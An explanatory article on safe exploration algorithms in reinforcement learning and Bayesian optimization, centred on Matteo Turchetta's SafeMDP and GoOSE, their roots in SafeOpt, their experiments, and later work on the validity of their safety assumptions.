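# Matteo Turchetta's place in safe exploration research and its influence

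## The safe exploration problem and SafeOpt

Matteo Turchetta is a machine learning researcher who completed his doctorate in Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich in 2021 with the thesis *Safety and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. He is known for safe exploration algorithms, developed with Krause and Felix Berkenkamp, which let an agent learn about an unknown environment without taking unsafe actions in the process. They build on SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

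### Why ordinary exploration is dangerous

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, observes what follows, and comes to favour the actions that earned the most reward. To learn anything new, it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Standard exploration methods encourage this, some by giving the agent a bonus for entering states it has rarely visited, others by making it act at random some fraction of the time. In a simulator, the agent can start again after a bad action. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) point out in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that one unsafe action on a real robot may wreck the machine or harm its surroundings.

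The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. In general, the next state is partly random, but Turchetta and his co-authors work with a simpler version in which a known rule, s′ = τ(s, a), determines the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. The agent does not know the safety function f, which assigns a number to every state, and it must only visit states where f(s) ≥ h, for a fixed threshold h. For a rover, f might measure how gentle the slope is, with h set by the steepest slope the rover can climb.

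### Policies that can always come home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) traced the danger to ergodicity, an assumption usually considered harmless in exploration theory. Ergodicity means that some course of action leads from any state to any other or, informally, that the agent can eventually undo every mistake. This is false for most physical systems (a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it started), so the efficiency guarantees that depend on it do not hold for them.

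Their remedy restricts the agent to policies (rules for choosing actions) that keep a way back open. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would bring it to its starting state with probability at least 0.98, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the environment. The same return policy must be used for every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose that two maps are equally likely, and that the way back runs through the upper passage on one and the lower passage on the other. A way back exists on either map, but Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip as unsafe because an agent that cannot tell which map is true has no return plan it can rely on.

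Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy satisfies the definition is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check. It replaces the uncertain environment with its average, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated chance of return. The agent first solves for the best return policy and then for the best exploration policy that meets the condition. In the experiments, both problems were linear programs, which the agent had to solve again after every step because each step brought new information.

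In a simulation of a Mars rover on a 2 km by 1 km area, safe exploration at level 0.98 reduced the entropy of the terrain model (a measure of remaining uncertainty) by 7,680 over 15,000 steps. Ordinary exploration reduced it by only 3,214 because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Safe exploration took 5.86 seconds of planning per step, against 1.62 without the safety condition, on a grid of only 5,000 squares. At that rate, the whole run needs about a day of computing. Moldovan and Abbeel thought this was close to the computation needed for planning in a known environment, but Turchetta and colleagues called the approach computationally demanding even for small state spaces.

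A slow rover can tolerate a few seconds per step. A more serious limitation is that no theorem guarantees the agent will eventually explore everything it could safely reach. The stricter condition may exclude safe policies, and sometimes no policy meets it. On the Mars terrain, for example, exploration at level 1.0 was impossible.

### Predicting safety before measuring it

SafeOpt gets stronger guarantees by solving an easier problem, called a bandit setting, in which the agent doesn't move between states. The agent picks an option, such as a drug dose or a set of controller parameters, and receives a noisy measurement of its value. It may pick any other option next, so it can never get stuck. In the original version, a single function f is both the reward and the safety function. The agent looks for the option x with the highest f(x) and must never try one with f(x) below a safety threshold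 h.

The remaining difficulty is knowing that an option is safe before trying it. Sui and colleagues make this possible by assuming that similar options have similar values. If f could vary arbitrarily, measuring it at one option would give no information about the others. Making this assumption precise requires several tools.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that gives, for every input, a predicted value and an uncertainty. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice, k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), falls off with the distance d between the inputs at a rate set by the length ℓ. After some measurements y, the prediction μ and the variance σ² at an option x are

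μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

Here c(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured option, K holds the kernel values among the measured options, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements, with the most weight on options similar to x. The predictive variance is small near measured options and large far from them.

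From these two numbers comes the confidence interval, the range assumed to contain the true value:

μ(x) ± √β · σ(x)

The scaling factor β sets how cautious the agent is. If β is too small, the true value may lie outside the interval and the agent may step onto something unsafe. If β is too large, the agent hardly explores.

Choosing β correctly requires some limit on how badly behaved f can be, and the RKHS norm supplies it. (The letters stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a given kernel can build.) Functions in this family are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), or limits of such sums. For a finite sum the squared norm is

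‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A function that varies slowly needs only small weights, but one that varies faster than the kernel implies needs large weights that nearly cancel, which makes its norm large. The user of SafeOpt must supply an upper bound B on the squared norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) notes that, given such a bound, the confidence intervals hold with high probability even if an adversary picks the function.

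The last quantity needed is the Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast f can change with distance: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′). If an option has the value 3 and L is 1, every option within distance 2 has a value of at least 1.

### How SafeOpt chooses what to measure

The algorithm begins with a safe seed, one or more options that the user already knows to be safe. A physician might start from a well-studied therapy. Each round then runs as follows.

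1. The algorithm updates the GP and computes a confidence interval for every option. It intersects the new interval with the earlier ones, so that intervals only ever shrink. Call the lower end l(x) and the upper end u(x).
2. It computes the safe set. An option x′ belongs to it if some option x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Even if x is as bad as its interval allows, and f falls from there as steeply as it can, x′ still clears the threshold.
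3. It finds the expanders, the safe options whose measurement could certify new ones. The test uses the upper end: x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set.
4. It finds the potential maximisers, the safe options whose upper end is at least as high as the best lower end in the safe set. Any other safe option is certainly worse than one the algorithm already has, provided the intervals are right.
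5. Among all expanders and potential maximisers, it measures the option with the widest interval.

SafeOpt uses a pessimistic estimate to certify an option as safe and an optimistic one to choose where to measure next. If the optimistic estimate in step 3 is wrong, the only harm is a wasted measurement, since the algorithm measures only inside the safe set.

Suppose that positions are numbered along a strip, the threshold is 0, the Lipschitz constant is 0.5 per step, and position 0 is the seed, with an interval of [0.4, 2.0]. The lower end of that interval cannot certify a neighbour, because 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, but a value at the upper end would, because 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Position 0 is therefore an expander, and the algorithm measures it. If the measurement narrows the interval to [1.2, 1.6], the worst case two steps away is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, which is safe, and the worst case three steps away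 is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which is not. The algorithm has then certified positions −2 to 2 after measuring only position 0. It can next measure position 2, where a lower end of 0.6 would be enough to certify position 3.

### The guarantee and its limit

Sui and colleagues proved two things about this procedure. They assume that the seed is safe, that L and B are valid bounds, and that the noise is bounded and averages zero whatever happened before. They set the scaling factor in round t to

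βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

where δ is the probability of failure that the user will accept and γₜ is the most information about f that t measurements could yield. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option that SafeOpt ever measures is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it identifies an option whose value is within ε of the best reachable one. The probability covers the whole run, not each round separately.

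The safety half holds because the worst-case reasoning in step 2 is correct whenever all the intervals contain the true values. For the other half, the proof shows that uncertainty among the expanders keeps falling until the safe set grows or there is nothing left to add. The bound on the number of rounds increases with the size of the reachable region and with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε at least quadruples the bound.

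SafeOpt's restriction to reachable options matters because no chain of certificates can cross an unsafe gap. Suppose that the true value on the strip dips to −0.2 at position 5 and climbs to its maximum of 3 at position 12. SafeOpt will never find this maximum. To certify position 6 from position 4, it would need a value of at least 1.0 at position 4, but then the value at position 5 could not be below 0.5. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes the same obstacle, where the safe region around the optimum is separate from the one around the seed.

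The seed can fail to expand even without an unsafe gap. If the true value were 0.4 at every position, the whole strip would be safe, but the seed could never certify its neighbour because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. This second limit comes from relying on the Lipschitz constant alone. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that accepts an option when the GP's own lower confidence bound there clears the threshold, which can get further when the kernel is informative. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) instead requires the user to know more safe options at the start, which allows it to aim for the global optimum. The reachable optimum is a sensible target when the user has only one safe option and a bound on how fast the values change.

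### The experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two alternatives. GP-UCB, a standard method, measures the option with the highest upper confidence bound and ignores safety. Safe-UCB, a simple variant, applies the same rule only within the certified safe set and does not use expanders.

The first test used 100 functions drawn from a GP on a 50 by 50 grid, with 100 random safe seeds for each function and 100 rounds per run. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum than Safe-UCB. Safe-UCB sometimes stayed at a local optimum because it ignored poor options at the edge of the safe set, though measuring them would have expanded the set to include better ones. GP-UCB found values above the reachable optimum, as expected for a method that could cross unsafe regions, but some of its measurements were unsafe.

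In the second test, the algorithms recommended films from the MovieLens dataset, which holds ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The threshold was the mean of all ratings, and the algorithms could only suggest films that the user had rated. GP-UCB fell below the threshold much sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB, which made unsafe suggestions only very rarely. For one user, whose seed was *Return of the Jedi*, GP-UCB's fourth suggestion was already below the threshold.

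The third used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, taken from 351 electrical stimulations in 126 electrode configurations. Bad configurations are often painful and hinder rehabilitation. GP-UCB again soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

These results support SafeOpt's safety claim better than they support its use of expanders. SafeOpt clearly outperformed Safe-UCB only in the synthetic test, where the functions matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly. On the films it reached a slightly larger set, and on the rat data the two methods sampled configurations of nearly equal average value. The rat experiment also relied on existing recordings, with a kernel fitted to stimulation data. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues later used StageOpt, a successor to SafeOpt, to choose stimulation for patients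 with spinal cord injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

Engineers also adopted the method. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig separated safety from reward, so that a quadrotor could improve its flight while respecting several limits. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) calls SafeOpt's confidence bounds the most popular way to identify a safe set. It lists uses on quadrotors, rotational drives and legged robots, mostly with the bounds' scaling factor fixed at 2 or 3 instead of calculated from the theorem's formula.

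In all of these uses, the agent can try any certified option next, regardless of which one it tried last, but where a rover can go next depends on where it is. The floor of a crater may be flat and safe to stand on, but the rover has to drive down the wall to get there and may be unable to drive back up. SafeOpt cannot represent such limits on movement, and Turchetta set out to add them in his first paper with Berkenkamp and Krause.

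## How Turchetta extended SafeOpt to moving agents

Turchetta and colleagues published the SafeMDP algorithm in 2016 for agents that must travel to a state to measure it. Like SafeOpt, it uses nearby measurements to certify that a state is safe. It adds the requirement that the agent can reach the state and return from it by passing only through certified states.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

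Suppose the agent has a set S of states it may visit and has measured the safety function f to within ε everywhere in S. Three sets determine which states it may add.

- Safe(S) contains S and every state s for which some s′ in S satisfies f(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. This is SafeOpt's worst-case test, with ε subtracted because the measurements are noisy.
- Reach(S) contains S and every state that the agent can enter from S with a single action.
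- Return(S) contains S and every state in Safe(S) from which some sequence of actions leads back to S without leaving Safe(S).

The agent may add only the states that lie in all three:

Expand(S) = Safe(S) ∩ Reach(S) ∩ Return(S)

Applying this operation repeatedly, starting from the safe seed, until nothing changes gives the safely reachable region. No algorithm that knows f only to within ε can certify a larger region without risking a visit to an unsafe state. The region expands one step at a time, but the agent's return path may be any length and may pass through states that it has certified but never visited.

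The strip from the SafeOpt example shows the difference. After measuring position 0, the agent had certified positions −2 to 2. Suppose a one-way gate now lets the agent move from position 1 to position 2 but not back, so it can leave position 2 only by moving to position 3, which is uncertified. SafeOpt would admit position 2 because its worst-case value, 0.2, passes the safety test. SafeMDP would exclude it because the agent has no certified route out.

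This can change without a visit to position 2. Suppose the agent measures position 1, and the measurement raises the lower end of the interval there to 1.1. The worst case at position 3, two steps away, is then 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1, so position 3 also passes the safety test. If a side path runs from position 3 back to position 1, the agent has a certified loop, and SafeMDP admits position 2.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why the agent needs a way back if every state it visits is safe. Being able to return keeps the agent safe and lets it continue exploring. An agent at position 2 that had to keep moving would have no certified move left. If it could stay there forever, it would come to no harm but would learn nothing more.

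### The SafeMDP loop

The true values of f are unknown, so the algorithm uses the upper and lower bounds of their confidence intervals. Its safe seed must be connected, meaning the agent can get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself.

1. The algorithm updates the GP and the confidence intervals, and certifies every state that passes the worst-case test from some state in the previous safe set.
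2. Among the certified states, it keeps those that the agent can reach in one step from the previous safe set and from which a certified path leads back to it. These form the new safe set.
3. It finds the expanders in the new safe set with SafeOpt's optimistic test. It has no use for potential maximisers, because its only task is to map the region.
4. It picks the expander with the widest confidence interval as the next place to measure.
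5. It plans the shortest path there through certified states, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes in a network. The agent travels along the path and takes the measurement.

The loop ends when there are no expanders left, or when none has an interval wider than ε.

Step 5 requires a safe path, and Turchetta and colleagues prove that one always exists. The seed is connected, and each state added to the safe set can be reached in one step from the earlier set and has a certified route back to it. So as the set grows, the agent can still get from any state in it to any other.

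SafeMDP avoids the repeated linear programs of Moldovan and Abbeel's method by modeling safety separately from movement. Only the safety function is uncertain, so the agent can look for a way back by searching a known network of states. This requires the agent to know in advance where every action leads.

### The guarantee

The theorem takes over SafeOpt's assumptions and its formula for the scaling factor βₜ, and adds the connected seed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the agent's path is safe, including those it merely passes through on the way to a measurement. With the same probability, the algorithm explores the whole safely reachable region to within ε. Its safe set ends up containing every state that an agent with ε-accurate knowledge could certify, and none that would be out of reach for an agent with perfect knowledge. This takes at most t* measurements, where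 t* is the smallest integer satisfying

t* / (βₜ* γₜ*) ≥ C · N / ε²

Here N is the number of states the agent could safely explore if it knew the safety function perfectly, γ is again the most information the measurements could yield, and C depends on the noise. A safety function that can change quickly from state to state has a larger γ, so the agent needs more measurements. Turchetta and his coauthors knew of no earlier proof of full exploration in an MDP under a safety constraint.

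The bound covers the number of measurements but not the distance the agent travels between them. The most uncertain expander may be at the far end of the safe set, and the next one may be back where the agent came from. One reviewer worried that a robot might oscillate between distant extremes, and the published paper acknowledges that the rule can produce long paths between measurements.

### The Mars simulation

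Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a model of the Martian surface made from satellite images. The simulated rover was the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the safety threshold at a more cautious 25 degrees. On a grid of one-metre squares, the rover may therefore climb at most about 0.47 metres per move.

Whether a move is safe depends on its direction, so safety had to be a property of actions. Turchetta and his coauthors therefore inserted an extra state for each action in each square. The rover passes through this state on its way to the next square, and the state holds the action's safety value. The algorithm itself needs no change. Downhill moves always pass the safety test, however steep, which is why a crater can trap the rover.

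The area measured 120 by 70 metres. The rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it could not climb in one corner and a crater it could not leave in another. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action, with β fixed at 2 instead of the value in the theorem. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The four alternatives did much worse:

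- Without the returnability condition, the rover soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target.
- Without the safety condition, the algorithm treated every square as reachable, because the movement model describes Mars as flat. The rover crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action.
- With random exploration, the rover covered some ground and then attempted an unsafe action.
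- Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area, because it measured whatever was most uncertain, whether or not this could enlarge the safe set.

On this map, the agent needed to check both that a state was safe and that it could get back from it. The simulation is also better evidence for the value of expanders than SafeOpt's own experiments were. But it used only one map, and three of the four alternatives were SafeMDP with a part removed. Another reviewer objected that the paper did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method or any other reasonable competitor.

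Wachi, Sui and colleagues later ran that comparison in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (2018). SafeMDP explored more of the map than Moldovan and Abbeel's method in all three settings. It covered 10.6% against 8.6% on random grids, 6.7% against 5.8% on one Martian landscape, and 15.3% against 12.9% on a second. On the grids, the difference is no larger than the spread between runs. SafeMDP also collected the least reward, as expected, since it is not designed to maximize reward. It collected none on the second landscape, where Moldovan and Abbeel's method collected 45.

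### Exploring for a purpose

Wachi and colleagues wanted an agent that explores only where it might pay. They kept SafeMDP's definition of the safe set and sorted the remaining states into unsafe ones, which the agent can rule out with high confidence, and uncertain ones. Their agent then solves two versions of the MDP. The optimistic version treats uncertain states as safe, and the pessimistic version treats them as unsafe. If a state is worth much more in the optimistic version, a large reward may lie beyond some uncertain ground nearby, and it is worth finding out whether the agent can cross it. The agent moves to the safe state with the highest value of

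η · J_opt + (1 − η) · J_pess

where J_opt and J_pess are the estimated future rewards in the two versions. The weight η, set to 0.5 in the tests, controls how optimistic the agent is.

This agent collected 36 and 67 units of reward on the two Martian landscapes, against 29 and 45 for Moldovan and Abbeel's method, while exploring less of the terrain. An agent that knew the safety and reward functions from the start collected 63 and 458, so the new agent still fell far short of the possible reward on the second landscape. Its theoretical guarantee is also weaker than SafeMDP's. The proof shows that the agent's estimates of future reward eventually become accurate, but not that the agent will find a safe path to a goal whenever one exists.

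Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, combined goal-directed exploration with a guarantee like SafeMDP's. Their algorithm, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), applies both to bandit problems like SafeOpt's and to agents that move. They objected that earlier methods map the whole safe set even when the task does not require it. For example, StageOpt, by Sui and colleagues, first measures only expanders until it has mapped the safe region, and then looks for the best option inside. This suits problems where safety and performance need different kinds of measurement, such as a clinical trial in which patients are first asked only about comfort. But if the best option lies in the middle of the region, most of the measurements along the boundary are unnecessary. Turchetta and colleagues show an example in which StageOpt keeps measuring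 near the boundary although the best option is already known to be safe.

### How GoOSE chooses its measurements

GoOSE uses an outside algorithm, called the oracle, to propose what the agent should do to accomplish its task. The oracle need not account for safety, and in a bandit problem it might be GP-UCB. GoOSE determines whether the agent can safely carry out each proposal.

It maintains two safe sets. The pessimistic set contains everything that passes the tests for safety, reachability and returnability when f is as low as the confidence intervals allow. The agent acts only inside this set. The optimistic set contains everything that would pass if f were as high as the intervals allow, less the margin ε. The oracle may propose only what is in the optimistic set, because anything outside it is either unsafe or something the agent could never certify at that accuracy.

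For each proposal, GoOSE works as follows.

1. If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the agent carries it out, and the oracle learns from the result.
2. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the states whose safety is still uncertain by how much they matter to the proposal. One priority rule puts first the states with the cheapest path to the proposal through the optimistic set.
3. It looks for safe states whose measurement could certify a state at the top of this ranking. If there are none, it moves down the ranking until it finds some. It ignores safe states whose value it already knows to within ε.
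4. The agent measures the most uncertain of the states found, and GoOSE updates both sets.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the proposal either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. If it drops out, the oracle has to propose something else.

In the strip example without the gate, the oracle might propose position 4. Positions −2 and 2 are the ends of the certified stretch, and both have intervals with an upper end of 2.0. Both are expanders in SafeMDP, which may measure either. GoOSE measures position 2, which could certify position 4 because 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, but not position −2, because 2.0 − 3.0 is negative. If every uncertain state has the same priority, GoOSE chooses its measurements exactly as SafeMDP does.

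GoOSE also enlarges its safe set faster from the same data. SafeMDP extends the set by one step of movement per round, so after certifying positions 1 and 2 it adds position 1 in one round and position 2 in the next. GoOSE repeats the expansion until it can add no more positions, so it adds both at once.

The theorem holds for any priority rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and the number of safety measurements has an upper bound of the same form as SafeMDP's. A poor priority rule can waste measurements but does not weaken the safety guarantee. GoOSE approaches the bound only if the oracle's proposals force it to explore everything. Turchetta and colleagues show that the agent ends up carrying out the decisions the oracle would have made if it had known a suitable safe set from the start. If the oracle has been proven to approach the best option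 over time, that proof still applies inside the safe set, apart from the measurements spent on safety.

### Fewer measurements, longer journeys

The bandit tests compared GoOSE, using GP-UCB as its oracle, with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions with one input and 10 with two. GoOSE approached the best safely reachable value faster than either. Its advantage was larger with two inputs, where the safe set has a longer boundary and the other methods have more irrelevant points to measure.

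For moving agents, GoOSE had to find a safe path from a start to a goal. It was compared with SafeMDP, which cannot take a goal into account, and with the method of Wachi and colleagues, which was given a reward for getting close to the goal. The first test used 800 synthetic worlds, 100 in each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 tiles. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find its first path.

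The second test used 64 scenarios on Martian terrain, with four start-goal pairs at each of 16 locations. The maps were 100 to 150 tiles wide, and each tile was 10 metres across. The table gives the average results as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

| Measure | GoOSE | Wachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements to find the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Exploration cost | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

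GoOSE's large gain over SafeMDP is to be expected, because SafeMDP ignores the goal. The comparison with the method of Wachi and colleagues is more informative. GoOSE needed somewhat fewer measurements and far less computing, because their method solves two MDPs at every step. But their agent's exploration cost was about an eighteenth of GoOSE's, because their method considers travel when choosing each move, while GoOSE, like SafeMDP, tries to limit measurements. Their method may be the better choice for a rover that can measure easily but drives slowly, provided the operator can do without a guarantee that it will find a path. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could give lower priority to states far from the agent's current position, which would preserve its guarantee, but they report no test of this.

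GoOSE's advantage over SafeOpt in bandit problems has also proved less general than the first tests suggested. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven, Krause and colleagues (2024) found that GoOSE does not always need fewer measurements, and that it did poorly on a problem with one input and on tuning the controller of a simulated quadcopter. They blame its greedy rule for expanding the safe set, which in their tests prioritised the states closest to the oracle's proposal. The oracle, GP-UCB, can also waste measurements, because it starts with no information about distant options and may well propose a poor one far from the safe set. GoOSE then keeps trying to certify that option as safe, typically until it has measured the whole initial safe set to within ε. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the worst case and does not guarantee an improvement on SafeOpt. How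 much GoOSE saves therefore depends on how well its expansion rule suits the problem and on whether the oracle's early proposals are worth pursuing.

SafeMDP and GoOSE also treat the world as a network of separate states with simple moves between them, such as one square to the left or right. A car moves continuously and cannot turn on the spot, and dividing its possible positions and speeds into a fine enough grid takes a great deal of computing. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, including Turchetta, extended returnability and goal-directed exploration to such systems in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024). Their algorithm, SageMPC, plans a trajectory to a place worth measuring and then on to a known safe set, and replans whenever it gets new information. They demonstrated it on a simulated car among unknown obstacles. Their bound on the number of measurements no longer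 depends on how finely the space is divided. It also holds if the agent measures any certified place whose interval is at least ε wide, so a car need not cross the whole map to reach the most uncertain one.

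## What the safety guarantee assumes and how later work relaxed it

The safety theorems for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and GoOSE hold only if the confidence intervals are valid, the Lipschitz constant is large enough and the seed is safe. SafeMDP and GoOSE also require the exact outcome of every action to be known. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the agent may certify an unsafe state as safe, and the theorem no longer bounds the probability of that error.

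### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

The theorems require β to be calculated from a bound on the RKHS norm, but hardly anyone does this in practice. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in the SafeMDP experiments and at 3 in those for GoOSE, because the theorem's formula gives values too large to be useful. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, its second term, 300 γ log³(t/δ), is already about 29,000 in the first round. The interval would then extend about 170 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, and the agent would hardly ever certify anything new.

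Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often this shortcut fails. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each, and fitted a GP with the correct kernel to every dataset. With β = 2 (they write the interval as μ ± βσ, without the square root), the function left the interval at one or more points for 27% of datasets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the interval must have held almost always for some functions and failed very often for others.

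A function can leave its interval without causing harm, for example where the agent never goes. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They compared the fixed β with a variant they call Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates the factor from a newer and much tighter bound:

β = B + (R/σₙ) · √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) − 2 ln δ)

Here B bounds the norm itself, not its square, and R limits the size of the noise. The other symbols mean the same as in the GP formulas. The table also includes LoSBO, a method by the same researchers that does not use the norm. "Final performance" is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the function's maximum that the algorithm had covered by the end.

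| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

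With the correct bound, no runs were unsafe, but in almost a third of them the algorithm could not begin to explore. Doubling the bound raised that share to two thirds. When the bound was too low, the average rate of unsafe runs stayed below the 1% that δ allows. However, the theorem guarantees at most 1% for every function, and the rate on the worst one was 13%. Even with a correct norm, Real-β-SafeOpt made unsafe measurements when Fiedler and colleagues made the kernel's length ℓ four times too large.

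Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β has often worked on real robots. They object that SafeOpt is meant for problems where even one failure is unacceptable, yet a user who finds a good β by trial and error must risk failures first. They did not test SafeMDP or GoOSE, but both use the same kind of confidence interval to certify states as safe. SafeMDP's accident-free run on Mars terrain is therefore evidence that β = 2 was large enough for that map, but it did not test the theorem.

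Real-β-SafeOpt still needs the norm bound B. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they know about a system. Measurements alone cannot provide it, because a function can match all of them and still oscillate sharply in between, which can make its norm arbitrarily large.

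Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from data by adding an assumption about what the function is likely to look like. After each measurement, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, up to noise. It calculates their norms, discards a few of the largest, and uses the largest remaining one as its bound. A neural network estimates the norm separately, and the bound cannot fall below that estimate. As measurements accumulate, the random functions differ less and the bound tightens.

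The bound was too low for only two of 200 test functions. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements when its user guessed a norm of 1, and did not find the optimum in the available time when the user guessed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum. It also improved the balancing controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. With the settings in these experiments, the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and even that holds only with 99% confidence. The proof also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that true functions come from, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief. The 200 test functions were sums of randomly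 placed kernel bumps, much like the random functions themselves, so they barely test this belief. The pendulum is better evidence, but it is only one system.

Other researchers try to make the intervals less conservative. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a tighter error bound for Gaussian noise, which lets the algorithm certify a larger region as safe from the same data.

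### How fast safety can change

If the user sets the Lipschitz constant L too low, the agent can certify unsafe places. On the strip, it certified position 2 because it assumed the safety value could fall by at most 0.5 per step. If the value can fall by 0.7 per step, it may be as low as 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 there. Setting L too high is safe but can stop exploration altogether. At 1.3 per step, the agent can't certify any new position from its measurement at position 0.

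LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) relies on L even more heavily than SafeOpt does, and in return needs no bound on the RKHS norm. It adds an option x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where y is the latest measurement, taken at x, and E is the largest error that noise can cause. The proof is short. The true value at x is at least y − E, and between x and x′ it can fall by at most L · d(x, x′). The GP now only helps to choose where to measure, so the user can tune β freely without affecting safety. If L and E are valid, every measurement is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

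LoSBO also performed best in the comparison. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that its β of 2, too small for valid intervals, makes it explore more aggressively, which is harmless when the intervals no longer determine safety. However, LoSBO loses SafeOpt's proof that the algorithm eventually finds the best reachable option, because that proof relies on the GP's shrinking intervals to enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck on some unusual functions, though they did not encounter any. SafeMDP's safety test has the same form as SafeOpt's, so the same substitution should work there, but its proof of full exploration would face the same difficulty.

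Tokmak and colleagues object that the user does not know L or E either, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. Measuring the function to find L doesn't help, because those measurements would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues grant that users rarely know the exact constant and that a very cautious value slows exploration. They reply that L at least has a plain meaning, the steepest possible slope, which an engineer may be able to bound from physics or a detailed simulation.

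Their experiments do not settle this dispute. The researchers calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which no real user could do. The results therefore show how well LoSBO explores with a good value of L, but they do not show how often users will have one.

Tokmak and colleagues take the opposite route and replace L with their estimate of the norm, using the inequality

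|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′))

A user therefore needs only a slope limit or a norm. The slope limit seems the better choice where the physics is well understood, because other engineers can check it. Where nobody can justify a limit, the estimated norm at least adapts to the data, but its guarantee depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

### Starting from somewhere safe

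Without a safe seed, these methods have nothing to compare new options with, so the first trial might be unsafe. For robots, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) suggest in *GoSafeOpt* finding a seed from a simulator, a physical model or controlled experiments. The seed need not perform well, so a policy that barely moves a mobile robot could be enough.

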